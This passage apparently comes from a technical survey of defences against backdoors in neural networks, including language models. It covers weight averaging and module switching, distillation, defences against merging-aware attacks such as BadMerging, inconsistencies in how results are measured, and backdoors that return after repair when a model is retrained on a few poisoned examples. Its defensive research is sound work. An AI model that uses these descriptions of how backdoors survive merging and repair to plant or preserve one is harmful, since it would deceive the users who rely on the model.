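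The merge suppressed the backdoor better when the search found a higher-scoring assignment. Merging a clean model with one that had a rare-word backdoor left an ASR of 39.4% when the search stopped early (score −94.2) and 12.2% when it ran in full (score −75.0).

Each assignment produces two candidate networks, because either model can take either role. To choose between them, the defender needs 20 to 50 clean examples per class:

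1. For each original model and their average, the defender adjusts a random input until the model predicts a given class, and records the features in the final layer. They repeat this for every class.
2. They compare these features with those of clean examples from other classes. The class with the largest total difference is the suspected target, because a backdoored model can reach its target label through unusual features.
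3. They run clean examples from the other classes through both candidates. They keep the candidate whose features are least like those that the averaged model produced for the suspected class in the first step.

This takes less than a minute. The next table compares both candidates with averaging for pairs of backdoored RoBERTa-large models on SST-2. Each figure is the mean ASR of the pair's two attacks.

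| Backdoors in the two models | Averaging | Chosen candidate | Rejected candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare words, sentence | 31.9% | 22.0% | 31.2% |
| Rare words, synonyms | 62.2% | 40.4% | 72.4% |
| Rare words, paraphrase | 46.5% | 34.1% | 48.5% |
| Sentence, synonyms | 29.2% | 25.8% | 30.3% |
| Sentence, paraphrase | 20.5% | 19.4% | 19.2% |
| Synonyms, paraphrase | 51.1% | 52.9% | 49.6% |
| Mean | 40.2% | 32.4% | 41.9% |

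The selection step picked the better candidate in four of the six cases, including all those where the candidates differed greatly. The rejected candidates were slightly worse than averaging overall. Most of switching's advantage here therefore comes from the selection step, which requires clean examples that averaging doesn't need.

### Where switching helps

Switching did best when one of the two models was clean. When the other model had a backdoor triggered by rare words, switching left an ASR of 12.2%, compared with 39.3% for averaging and a baseline of 4.1%. Clean accuracy was 96.1% with either method.

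Other results were mixed. When Li and colleagues merged a clean AG News model with a backdoored one, switching left an attack success rate of 16.6% for the inserted sentence, compared with 56.6% for averaging. Switching did worse against the paraphrase attack, leaving 48.0% compared with 36.4%. At a poisoning rate of 1%, it was also worse for the SST-2 pair with rare words and an inserted sentence (50.9% against 42.8%). With three backdoored models, the two methods were nearly equal. Across four combinations, averaging left 9.2% to 20.7%, and switching left 8.7% to 18.1%.

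Switching can also reduce clean accuracy on images. On Tiny-ImageNet, Li and colleagues merged two vision transformers, one with a patch backdoor and the other with a WaNet backdoor. Switching reduced the average ASR to 0.4%, compared with 8.6% for averaging, but clean accuracy was 84.2% with switching and 88.2% with averaging.

An attacker who knows the assignment can plant the backdoor only in modules the defender will take from their model. Li and colleagues tested this attack on the pair with rare words and an inserted sentence, but the defender used two other assignments, found by searches with different random seeds. These left average ASRs of 14.3% and 31.5%, compared with 34.5% for averaging. Li and colleagues didn't report the ASR for the assignment the attacker knew. A defender should therefore run a new search and keep the result secret instead of using a published assignment.

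### Models that share a backdoor

Averaging cannot dilute a backdoor that all the models share, because if every *b*ᵢ is the same, their mean is the same backdoor at full strength. This could easily happen in a public repository, where several people may fine-tune copies of one backdoored model or train on the same poisoned dataset.

Li and colleagues tested a partial version of this problem with four models, two carrying each of two backdoors. Averaging all four produced exactly the same ASRs as averaging one model per backdoor, so the extra models gave no protection.

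| Backdoors, two models each | Averaging | Switching |
|---|---|---|
| Rare words, sentence | 31.9% | 20.5% |
| Rare words, synonyms | 62.2% | 55.7% |
| Rare words, paraphrase | 46.4% | 33.3% |

Switching did better than averaging in all three cases. But for the pair with rare words and synonyms, switching left 55.7% with four models and 40.4% with two, so extra copies of a backdoor can hurt switching too.

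Two backdoors may also overlap without the defender knowing. On CIFAR-10, Li and colleagues merged a vision transformer containing a patch backdoor with one containing a backdoor from PhysicalBA, an attack that uses objects as triggers. After averaging, both triggers had an ASR of 39.5%, and their ASRs were also equal under two other merging methods, which suggests that the merged model responded to both triggers in the same way. Switching reduced the ASR to about 18.5%. The clean model's ASR was 10.1%, which is too high for a network with 98.8% clean accuracy unless the test also counted images of the target class. The lowest ASR a defense could realistically reach in this test is therefore about 10%.

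Backdoors with opposite aims don't necessarily cancel out. When Li and colleagues averaged two SST-2 models with the same rare-word attack but opposite target labels, one backdoor still had an ASR of 78.0%, while the other had 2.4%. Switching weights between the models instead gave ASRs of 38.7% and 16.0%.

### Averaging outputs to train a new model

Defenders whose models have different architectures can average the models' outputs and train a new model to imitate the result, a technique called distillation. *Backdoor Defense via Aggregation of Outsourced Models using Multi-Stage Knowledge Distillation* (Heydari, Mansouri and Mahmoudi-Aznaveh, 2025) tested this on seven backdoored ResNet-34 networks. Each network had its own trigger, but all seven had the same target label, and three of the CIFAR-10 triggers were about 75% similar.

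They averaged the seven networks' class scores on a small clean set, which had 4,000 images for CIFAR-10. They then trained another ResNet-34 to match both these averages and the true labels. If *z* is the new model's scores, *z̄* the averaged scores and *σ* the softmax function, the loss is

$$L=\alpha T^2\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\sigma(z/T)\,\|\,\sigma(\bar z/T)\big)+(1-\alpha)L_{\mathrm{CE}}$$

KL measures how much the two sets of probabilities differ. The temperature *T* makes the probabilities less extreme, and *α* sets the balance between imitating the networks and learning the true labels. Finally, they trained a smaller ResNet-18 to imitate the new model on the same clean images. These images contain no triggers, so neither model is trained on the backdoored networks' responses to triggers.

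Heydari and colleagues compared the two models with votes among the seven networks. The table also gives triggered accuracy.

| CIFAR-10 method | Clean accuracy | ASR | Triggered accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One clean model | 85.3% | 2.9% | 76.7% |
| Averaging the seven outputs | 83.9% | 12.0% | 69.6% |
| Majority vote | 83.1% | 5.1% | 76.9% |
| Distilled ResNet-34 | 68.6% | 2.6% | 60.3% |
| Distilled ResNet-18 | 66.8% | 5.4% | 58.2% |

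On CIFAR-10, the majority vote was the better defence for most purposes. Its ASR was only 2.5 points higher than the distilled ResNet-34's. Its clean accuracy was 14.5 points higher, and its triggered accuracy matched the clean model's. The distilled model was less accurate on clean images than any of the seven backdoored networks, which scored between 72.9% and 78.8%. Heydari and colleagues attribute this to the small clean set.

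Distillation worked much better on MNIST's handwritten digits. Both distilled models had an ASR of 0.1% and a clean accuracy of 98.9%, while the majority vote left an ASR of 5.6%. But MNIST is easy enough that a network trained only on the clean digits might do nearly as well, and it would not inherit a backdoor. Heydari and colleagues didn't report this comparison, so it is unclear how much the seven networks contributed. The main practical advantage of distillation is size, since the smaller CIFAR-10 model has 2.8 million parameters, compared with 57.4 million for all seven networks.

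### Merging models for different tasks

Developers also merge models trained for different tasks, to get one network that can do them all. They add the changes from *k* fine-tuned models to the pretrained weights *θ*₀, with a coefficient *λ*ᵢ for each:

$$\theta_m=\theta_0+\sum_{i=1}^{k}\lambda_i\,\Delta\theta_i$$

The simple explanation of dilution does not apply here, because only one model has learned each task. Merging can therefore weaken the tasks as much as the backdoor. Zhu and colleagues merged six image classifiers, all fine-tuned from CLIP, a network pretrained on images and text. The separate models had an average clean accuracy of 83.22%, but the merged model had 63.62%.

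Some attackers also design their backdoors for merging. *Towards Merging-Conditional Backdoor Un-Alignment Against Large Language Models* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes such an attack, with an attack success rate above 85% after merging either two or three models.

Merging six models may not be enough to dilute a backdoor designed to survive merging. Zhu and colleagues tested one such attack, BadMerging. The attacker supplied only the model for CIFAR-100, a set of everyday photographs, but aimed the backdoor at another task, recognising types of car. After all six models were merged, the attack success rate (ASR) on the car task was 98.42%.

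Their defence, Linear Feature Path Minimization (LFPM), trains one more model to counteract the backdoor and merges it with the others. It requires a set of ordinary labelled images, for which they used 10,000 ImageNet photographs, but no images from the six tasks. It works as follows:

1. The defender divides the merged model's feature space into two parts. The clean part contains what the model needs to give correct labels, and the other part contains directions that contribute little to them.
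2. They train a visual prompt, a pattern added to every image. It must strongly change the second part of the merged model's features in a similar way for every image, while leaving the clean part of the pretrained model's features almost unchanged. The prompt serves as a substitute for the unknown trigger.
3. They train the new model, starting from the pretrained weights, to classify images correctly with and without the prompt. During this training, they also mix its features with those of the backdoored merged model and require the mixture to give correct labels, even when they alter the prompt to make this as hard as possible.
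4. They merge the new model's weights with those of the backdoored model.

The third step relies on cross-task linearity. If merging weights has nearly the same effect as mixing features, the defender can prepare the new model for the merge without building a merged network at every training step. Let Δ*θ*ₘ be the sum of changes in the backdoored merged model and Δ*θ*ₖ₊₁ the new model's change. The final weights are

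$$\theta'_m=\theta_0+(1-\alpha)\Delta\theta_m+\alpha\,\Delta\theta_{k+1}$$

The table compares LFPM with SAM and PAM, two defences that train a model to tolerate small changes to its weights. LoBAM is another attack designed for merging, in which the attacker trains only a small set of added weights. The ASRs are for the car task, and the clean accuracies are averages over all six tasks.

| Defence | BadMerging ASR | BadMerging clean accuracy | LoBAM ASR | LoBAM clean accuracy |
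|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.42% | 63.62% | 86.12% | 58.36% |
| SAM | 10.03% | 40.55% | 3.18% | 53.66% |
| PAM | 4.42% | 46.72% | 3.07% | 52.19% |
| LFPM | 0.49% | 58.67% | 3.84% | 54.45% |

LFPM was clearly better against BadMerging. The car dataset has 196 classes, so the baseline ASR would be about 0.2% if the model's errors fell evenly on the wrong labels, and the 0.49% ASR is close to that. Against LoBAM, LFPM's advantage was at most about two points of clean accuracy, and its ASR was slightly higher than SAM's and PAM's.

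The trigger also disrupted tasks that the attacker had not targeted. In the undefended merged model, adding the trigger changed 69.64% of predictions on the other five tasks. LFPM reduced this to 9.85%. Zhu and colleagues also tested an attack strengthened with knowledge of the defence. This attack had an ASR of 2.38% against LFPM and 18.14% against PAM.

Under BadMerging, clean accuracy fell from 62.16% to 45.66% on satellite images and from 43.05% to 33.28% on road signs, but by at most three points on the other four tasks. This may be because the extra model was trained on ImageNet photographs, which look less like satellite images and road signs than like the pictures in the other tasks. A developer who merges specialised models may therefore need to train the extra model on images closer to their own tasks.

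## The cost in clean accuracy, and how far reported results can be compared

Backdoor defences lose clean accuracy in five main ways:

- They retrain part of the network on few clean images, which caused most of *Trap and Replace*'s 5.6-point loss on CIFAR-10.
- They discard or unlearn clean examples by mistake, as Anti-Backdoor Learning and ESTI can.
- They refuse clean inputs, as BaDExpert does.
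- They train each voter on less data. When 50 voters trained on separate parts of CIFAR-10, their vote was right on only 70.16% of images.
- They prune or weaken neurons that the normal task also uses.

Weight averaging largely avoids these losses when all the models perform the same task. On four text datasets, merging six models changed average clean accuracy by at most one point.

### What a defence costs when the data are clean

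A developer who doesn't know whether a dataset is poisoned has to use the defence every time, even if most datasets are clean. Zhu and colleagues therefore ran Trapping and Removing and ten rival defences on unpoisoned data. The table shows the clean accuracy of seven networks, which use WRN-16-1 for CIFAR-10 and ResNet-18 for the road signs.

| Defence | CIFAR-10, unpoisoned | CIFAR-10, patch attack | Road signs, unpoisoned |
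|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.19% | 90.46% | 99.33% |
| Trapping and Removing | 90.37% | 89.85% | 98.90% |
| NAD | 87.34% | 86.57% | 97.01% |
| Fine-pruning | 86.44% | 87.21% | 94.94% |
| PDB | 82.60% | 81.60% | 92.91% |
| ESTI | 82.22% | 88.92% | 97.87% |
| Anti-Backdoor Learning | 70.35% | 86.11% | 83.90% |

ESTI and Anti-Backdoor Learning did worse when trained on unpoisoned CIFAR-10 than when trained on poisoned data. Zhu and colleagues explain that methods which split the training set treat part of it as poisoned even when all of it is clean. A trap loses less accuracy because its small branch captures only a few easy images, and the main branch can still learn from the rest.

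Whether a loss of clean accuracy is acceptable depends on how common attacks are. If 1% of datasets contain a backdoor and 1% of the inputs to each affected model carry the trigger, one input in 10,000 is an attack. On CIFAR-10, fine-pruning would stop about 94% of these attacks but cause about 475 extra errors per 10,000 ordinary inputs. It would be worthwhile only if a successful attack did at least about 500 times as much harm as an ordinary error. For Trapping and Removing, the threshold is about 80 times.

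Zhu and colleagues tested their own method and adjusted its settings for both datasets, so its first place needs independent confirmation. They also may not have rerun every rival method. Their attack success rates against Anti-Backdoor Learning, 3.04% for the patch attack and 16.23% for the blended attack, match its developers' figures to the second decimal. If they copied those figures, Anti-Backdoor Learning's 86.11% accuracy under attack and 70.35% accuracy on unpoisoned data come from different experiments.

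Abad and colleagues found the opposite pattern for Anti-Backdoor Learning. On unpoisoned CIFAR-100, its accuracy averaged 79.9% over four network types, the same as without a defence, which suggests that the unlearning stage changed almost nothing in those runs. Accuracy fell to 70.0% when they poisoned 0.5% of the data and to 17.9% when they poisoned 20%. On ImageNet, it fell from 69.7% without poison to 0.2% at a poisoning rate of 0.5%.

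### Average accuracy can hide large losses in single classes

Clean accuracy is an average, so it can stay the same while one class gets much worse. Song, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation*, measured the loss for each class *c* as

$$D_c=\max\big(0,\ A_c(\text{before repair})-A_c(\text{after repair})\big)$$

where *A*꜀ is the accuracy on that class. If one of 100 equally common classes loses 50 points, the average falls by only half a point, and gains in other classes can hide even that.

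In tests of six methods for repairing finished models, Adversarial Neuron Pruning lowered average accuracy on CIFAR-100 with a patch backdoor by 1.91 points, but it lowered accuracy on the attacker's target class by 52 points. Fine-pruning lowered average accuracy by 0.55 points and accuracy on the worst class by 16 points. D3 raised average accuracy by 0.72 points on a network with input-specific triggers, but accuracy on one class fell by about 25 points.

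A developer can't find the damage to clean accuracy by checking only the suspected target class. In 36 of the 48 combinations of dataset, attack and repair, the target class never lost the most accuracy. Different repair methods also tended to damage different classes.

The worst-class figures partly reflect chance, because CIFAR-100 has only 100 test images per class. If a repair randomly switched ten images in each class from right to wrong or from wrong to right, the worst of the 100 classes would lose about eight points. Chance could therefore explain some of the smaller losses, but not the 52-point loss.

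### Why published figures do not line up

The next table shows the conditions behind some of the main results, which are averaged over each paper's attacks. The baseline attack success rates (ASRs) for CIFAR-10 are estimated by assuming that errors are spread evenly across the wrong labels, while the baseline for film reviews was measured.

| Defence | Network and task | Poisoning rate | Clean images | Accuracy change | Remaining ASR | Baseline ASR |
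|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Trap and Replace* | WRN-16-1, CIFAR-10 | 10% | 2,500 | −5.6 points | 4.75% | 1.9% |
| Anti-Backdoor Learning | WRN-16-1, CIFAR-10 | 10% | none | +1.2 points | 7.69% | 1.7% |
| Trapping and Removing | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 10% | none | −1.1 points | 0.44% | 0.7% |
| BaDExpert | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | mostly 0.3% | 2,000 | −0.9 points | 5.1% | 0.8% |
| Weight averaging | BERT-base, film reviews | 20% | none | +0.5 points | 23.1% | 18.4% |

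Weight averaging leaves by far the highest ASR, but that ASR is less than five points above the baseline, about the same margin as BaDExpert's. The accuracy changes aren't comparable either. Anti-Backdoor Learning gains accuracy relative to an undefended network that the method's developers trained without image augmentation. Compared with Zhu and colleagues' stronger undefended network, it loses about four points under the patch attack.

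Results for fine-pruning differ widely even on one dataset. Zhu and colleagues used it against a patch backdoor in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, and it reduced the attack success rate (ASR) to 1.92% and lowered clean accuracy by 1.6 points. When Xie and colleagues tested it on the same type of network, dataset and attack, the ASR stayed at 100.0% and accuracy fell by 10.5 points. One likely reason is the poisoning rate, which was 10% in Zhu and colleagues' tests and mostly 0.3% in Xie and colleagues'.

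Song and colleagues also tested fine-pruning on a ResNet-18 with a patch backdoor. The attack success rate (ASR) fell to 2.23% and average accuracy didn't change. However, they tried several amounts of pruning and kept the most accurate network with an ASR of at most 10%, a choice that requires knowing the trigger.

Detectors add another difficulty, because researchers have to decide how to count refused inputs. Xie and colleagues count a refused clean input as an error and a refused triggered input as a failed attack. With *M* for the model, *y* for the true label, *t* for the target label and *G*(*x*) for the triggered image, their measures are

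$$\mathrm{CA}=P\big[M(x)=y\ \text{and}\ x\ \text{accepted}\big],\qquad \mathrm{ASR}=P\big[M(G(x))=t\ \text{and}\ G(x)\ \text{accepted}\big]$$

By this count, the detector SCALE-UP lowered the clean accuracy of a network without a backdoor from 94.1% to 77.0%, and BaDExpert lowered it to 93.1%. The detectors did not change the network, so the whole loss comes from inputs that the network classified correctly but the detector refused. A refusal may do less harm than a wrong label, because users can see the refusal.

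The ASR can change greatly depending on which images are counted. Suppose a detector refuses 950 of 1,000 triggered images, and the model gives the other 50 the target label. The ASR is 5% by Xie and colleagues' definition, but 100% if only accepted images are counted.

This may partly explain why reported results for BaDExpert differ so much. On ImageNet, its developers reported ASRs between 0.0% and 4.9%, while Abad and colleagues found average ASRs between 57.3% and 69.0%. In Abad and colleagues' tests on unpoisoned CIFAR-100, average accuracy was 82.4% with BaDExpert and 79.9% without a defense. A detector can't raise accuracy if refusals count as errors, so Abad and colleagues may have counted only accepted inputs, although the two averages could also cover different sets of networks.

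Abad and colleagues used each defence's default settings, although the learning rate that BaDExpert needs varies widely between networks. They acknowledge that the defaults probably made several defences perform worse than they could.

### What the survey of 183 papers found

Abad and colleagues surveyed papers published between 2018 and 2025, mainly at nine AI and security conferences. By their count, about 58% of the papers consider an adaptive attacker, although their introduction calls tests against such attackers very rare. Weak tests may therefore be a more common problem than missing ones.

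Only about 5% of the papers report running time, and only nine measure how well the attack is hidden. About 65% of the papers at AI conferences report the attack success rate, but only 48% report clean accuracy. At security conferences, about 80% report the attack success rate and only 39% report clean accuracy. Most papers don't discuss what the defence does to a model without a backdoor.

Abad and colleagues also ran their own tests of 15 defences, using five attacks, four network types and three datasets, which took more than 170 days of computing time. *Trap and Replace* reached 55.3% accuracy on unpoisoned CIFAR-100, compared with 79.9% without a defence. On ImageNet, it reached 14.7%, compared with about 69%. These losses are much larger than its developers found on CIFAR-10, probably because the new head has to learn more classes from few examples. A clean set of 2,500 images provides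 250 per class on CIFAR-10 but only 25 on CIFAR-100.

A defense that works on a hard dataset can fail on an easier one. Metasift, which looks for a clean subset of the training data, kept about 71% accuracy on ImageNet with an attack success rate of at most 1.4%, but its accuracy on CIFAR-100 never exceeded 12.6%.

When Abad and colleagues repeated one patch-attack experiment ten times on CIFAR-100, clean accuracy was stable for most defences, but the attack success rate (ASR) fluctuated strongly for more than half of them. A small difference between two published ASRs may therefore be due to chance if each comes from a single run.

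### Backdoors that return after a repair

A low ASR doesn't prove that a repair has removed the backdoor. Min, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, repaired backdoored networks with five methods, then trained them for five more epochs on 1,000 mostly clean images. These included less than 1% as many triggered images as the original attack used, or fewer than 25 if the attacker had poisoned 5% of CIFAR-10.

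All five repairs failed this test. The ASR rose by about 82 points in networks repaired with Adversarial Neuron Pruning and 85 points in those repaired with feature shift tuning. Networks that never had the backdoor kept a low ASR after the same training, so the repaired networks must have retained something that made the backdoor easier to learn.

Networks that Min and colleagues had fine-tuned on images with the real trigger and correct labels also resisted the extra training, after which their average ASR on CIFAR-10 was 2.22%. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't use this repair, but the result shows that more complete removal is possible.

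To find out why most repairs failed, Min and colleagues mixed the weights of the backdoored network, *W*₀, with those of the repaired one, *W*₁:

$$W(t)=(1-t)W_0+tW_1$$

For ordinary repairs, the ASR rose above 20% once *W*₀ made up somewhat more than half of the mixture, but for the repair with the real trigger, the ASR stayed low until *W*₀'s share reached about 80%. Min and colleagues conclude that ordinary repairs leave the weights too close to those of the backdoored network, so a little training can move them back.

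Their own defence, Path-Aware Minimization, therefore computes each training step at a point partway back towards *W*₀, which moves the repaired network further from *W*₀. The defence uses reconstructed triggers because the real one is unknown. After the extra training, the average ASR was 4.55% on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18 and 7.48% on Tiny-ImageNet. The repair itself lowered clean accuracy by 1.9 points on CIFAR-10 and 4.9 on Tiny-ImageNet.

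An attacker may not need to retrain the deployed network. Min and colleagues also trained a generator to add a faint perturbation to each triggered image, so that a repaired network would respond as its retrained copy did. This raised the ASR by 66 points on average. However, an attacker who can only query the deployed network can't make such a copy. When Min and colleagues used perturbations designed for one repair on networks with other repairs, the average ASR was 32.1%, which is probably closer to what such an attacker could achieve.

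In *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) later repeated the test on three repair methods and confirmed the problem, with the attack success rate (ASR) rising above 80% in most cases. They object to the proposed solution, Path-Aware Minimization, because it depends on BTI-DBF, a trigger-reconstruction method that can fail when the backdoor overlaps with normal features. In their tests, BTI-DBF left an ASR of 83.26% against the clean-label attack SIG.

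Their alternative, BI-BAU, creates images that activate the backdoor but still show the original object, then trains the network to label them correctly. The average ASR over eight attacks fell to 1.41%, and they report that it stays low after retraining. This repair was more thorough but also reduced clean accuracy more, by 4.3 points on average and by 10.5 points under SIG.

The same weakness appears in larger models. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) tested a seven-billion-parameter model that answers questions about images. After fine-pruning, 50 poisoned examples restored a high ASR. The ASR rose considerably more slowly after the paper's own method, which removes weight directions that the backdoor uses.

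*Suppression Is Not Erasure* (2026) tested a backdoor in a small set of weights added to a language model. The paper's defence reduced the attack success rate (ASR) to 0%, but one epoch of training on five poisoned examples raised it to 100%. The original language model stayed at 0% after the same training. In a second test, with phishing messages as the harmful output, the ASR after retraining was 100% for the repaired model and 25% for the original one. Some backdoors are easy to learn from scratch, so researchers also need to compare a repaired model with a clean one after retraining both.

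Min and colleagues did not test traps, BaDExpert or ensembles. A network trained alongside a trap may never learn much of the backdoor. But if it has learned to recognise the trigger and avoid the target label, a few poisoned examples might reverse that. This concern doesn't apply to BaDExpert, which never removes the backdoor.

### Computing time, memory and storage

The resources a defence needs depend mainly on how many networks the defender has to keep and run. In the next table, *k* is the number of models or separate parts of the training data, and *d* is the number of small parts each voter trains on in Finite Aggregation. The times in seconds are Zhu and colleagues' measurements on CIFAR-10.

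| Approach | Training | Networks kept | Networks run per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1,052 s | 1 | 1 |
| Trapping and Removing | 1,332 s | 1 | 1 |
| ESTI | 5,309 s | 1 | 1 |
| BaDExpert | two short fine-tuning runs | 3 | 3 |
| Averaging the weights of *k* finished models | none | 1 | 1 |
| Averaging the outputs of *k* finished models | none | *k* | *k* |
| Voting by *k* networks on separate parts | about as much as one network | *k* | *k* |
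| Finite Aggregation | about *d* times as much | *kd* | *kd* |

Training the *k* networks that vote takes little extra computation because each sees only 1/*k* of the data. Running them at the same time avoids most of the delay on each input but requires enough memory for all of them.

These differences matter most for large models. A language model with seven billion parameters takes up 14 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. Averaging the outputs of two such models requires 28 gigabytes, and averaging the outputs of ten requires 140 gigabytes. Averaging their weights produces a single 14-gigabyte model. The defender can add the models to a running total one at a time, and so never has to hold more than two in memory during the merge.

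Exchanging modules between a pair also produces one model, at the added cost of the 2.6-hour search for an assignment.

Isolating backdoors during training can take a lot of computation, because some methods repeatedly divide the data or train several networks. In Abad and colleagues' tests, three defences failed to finish within ten hours in some settings, and some ImageNet runs failed because they needed more than 300 gigabytes of memory.
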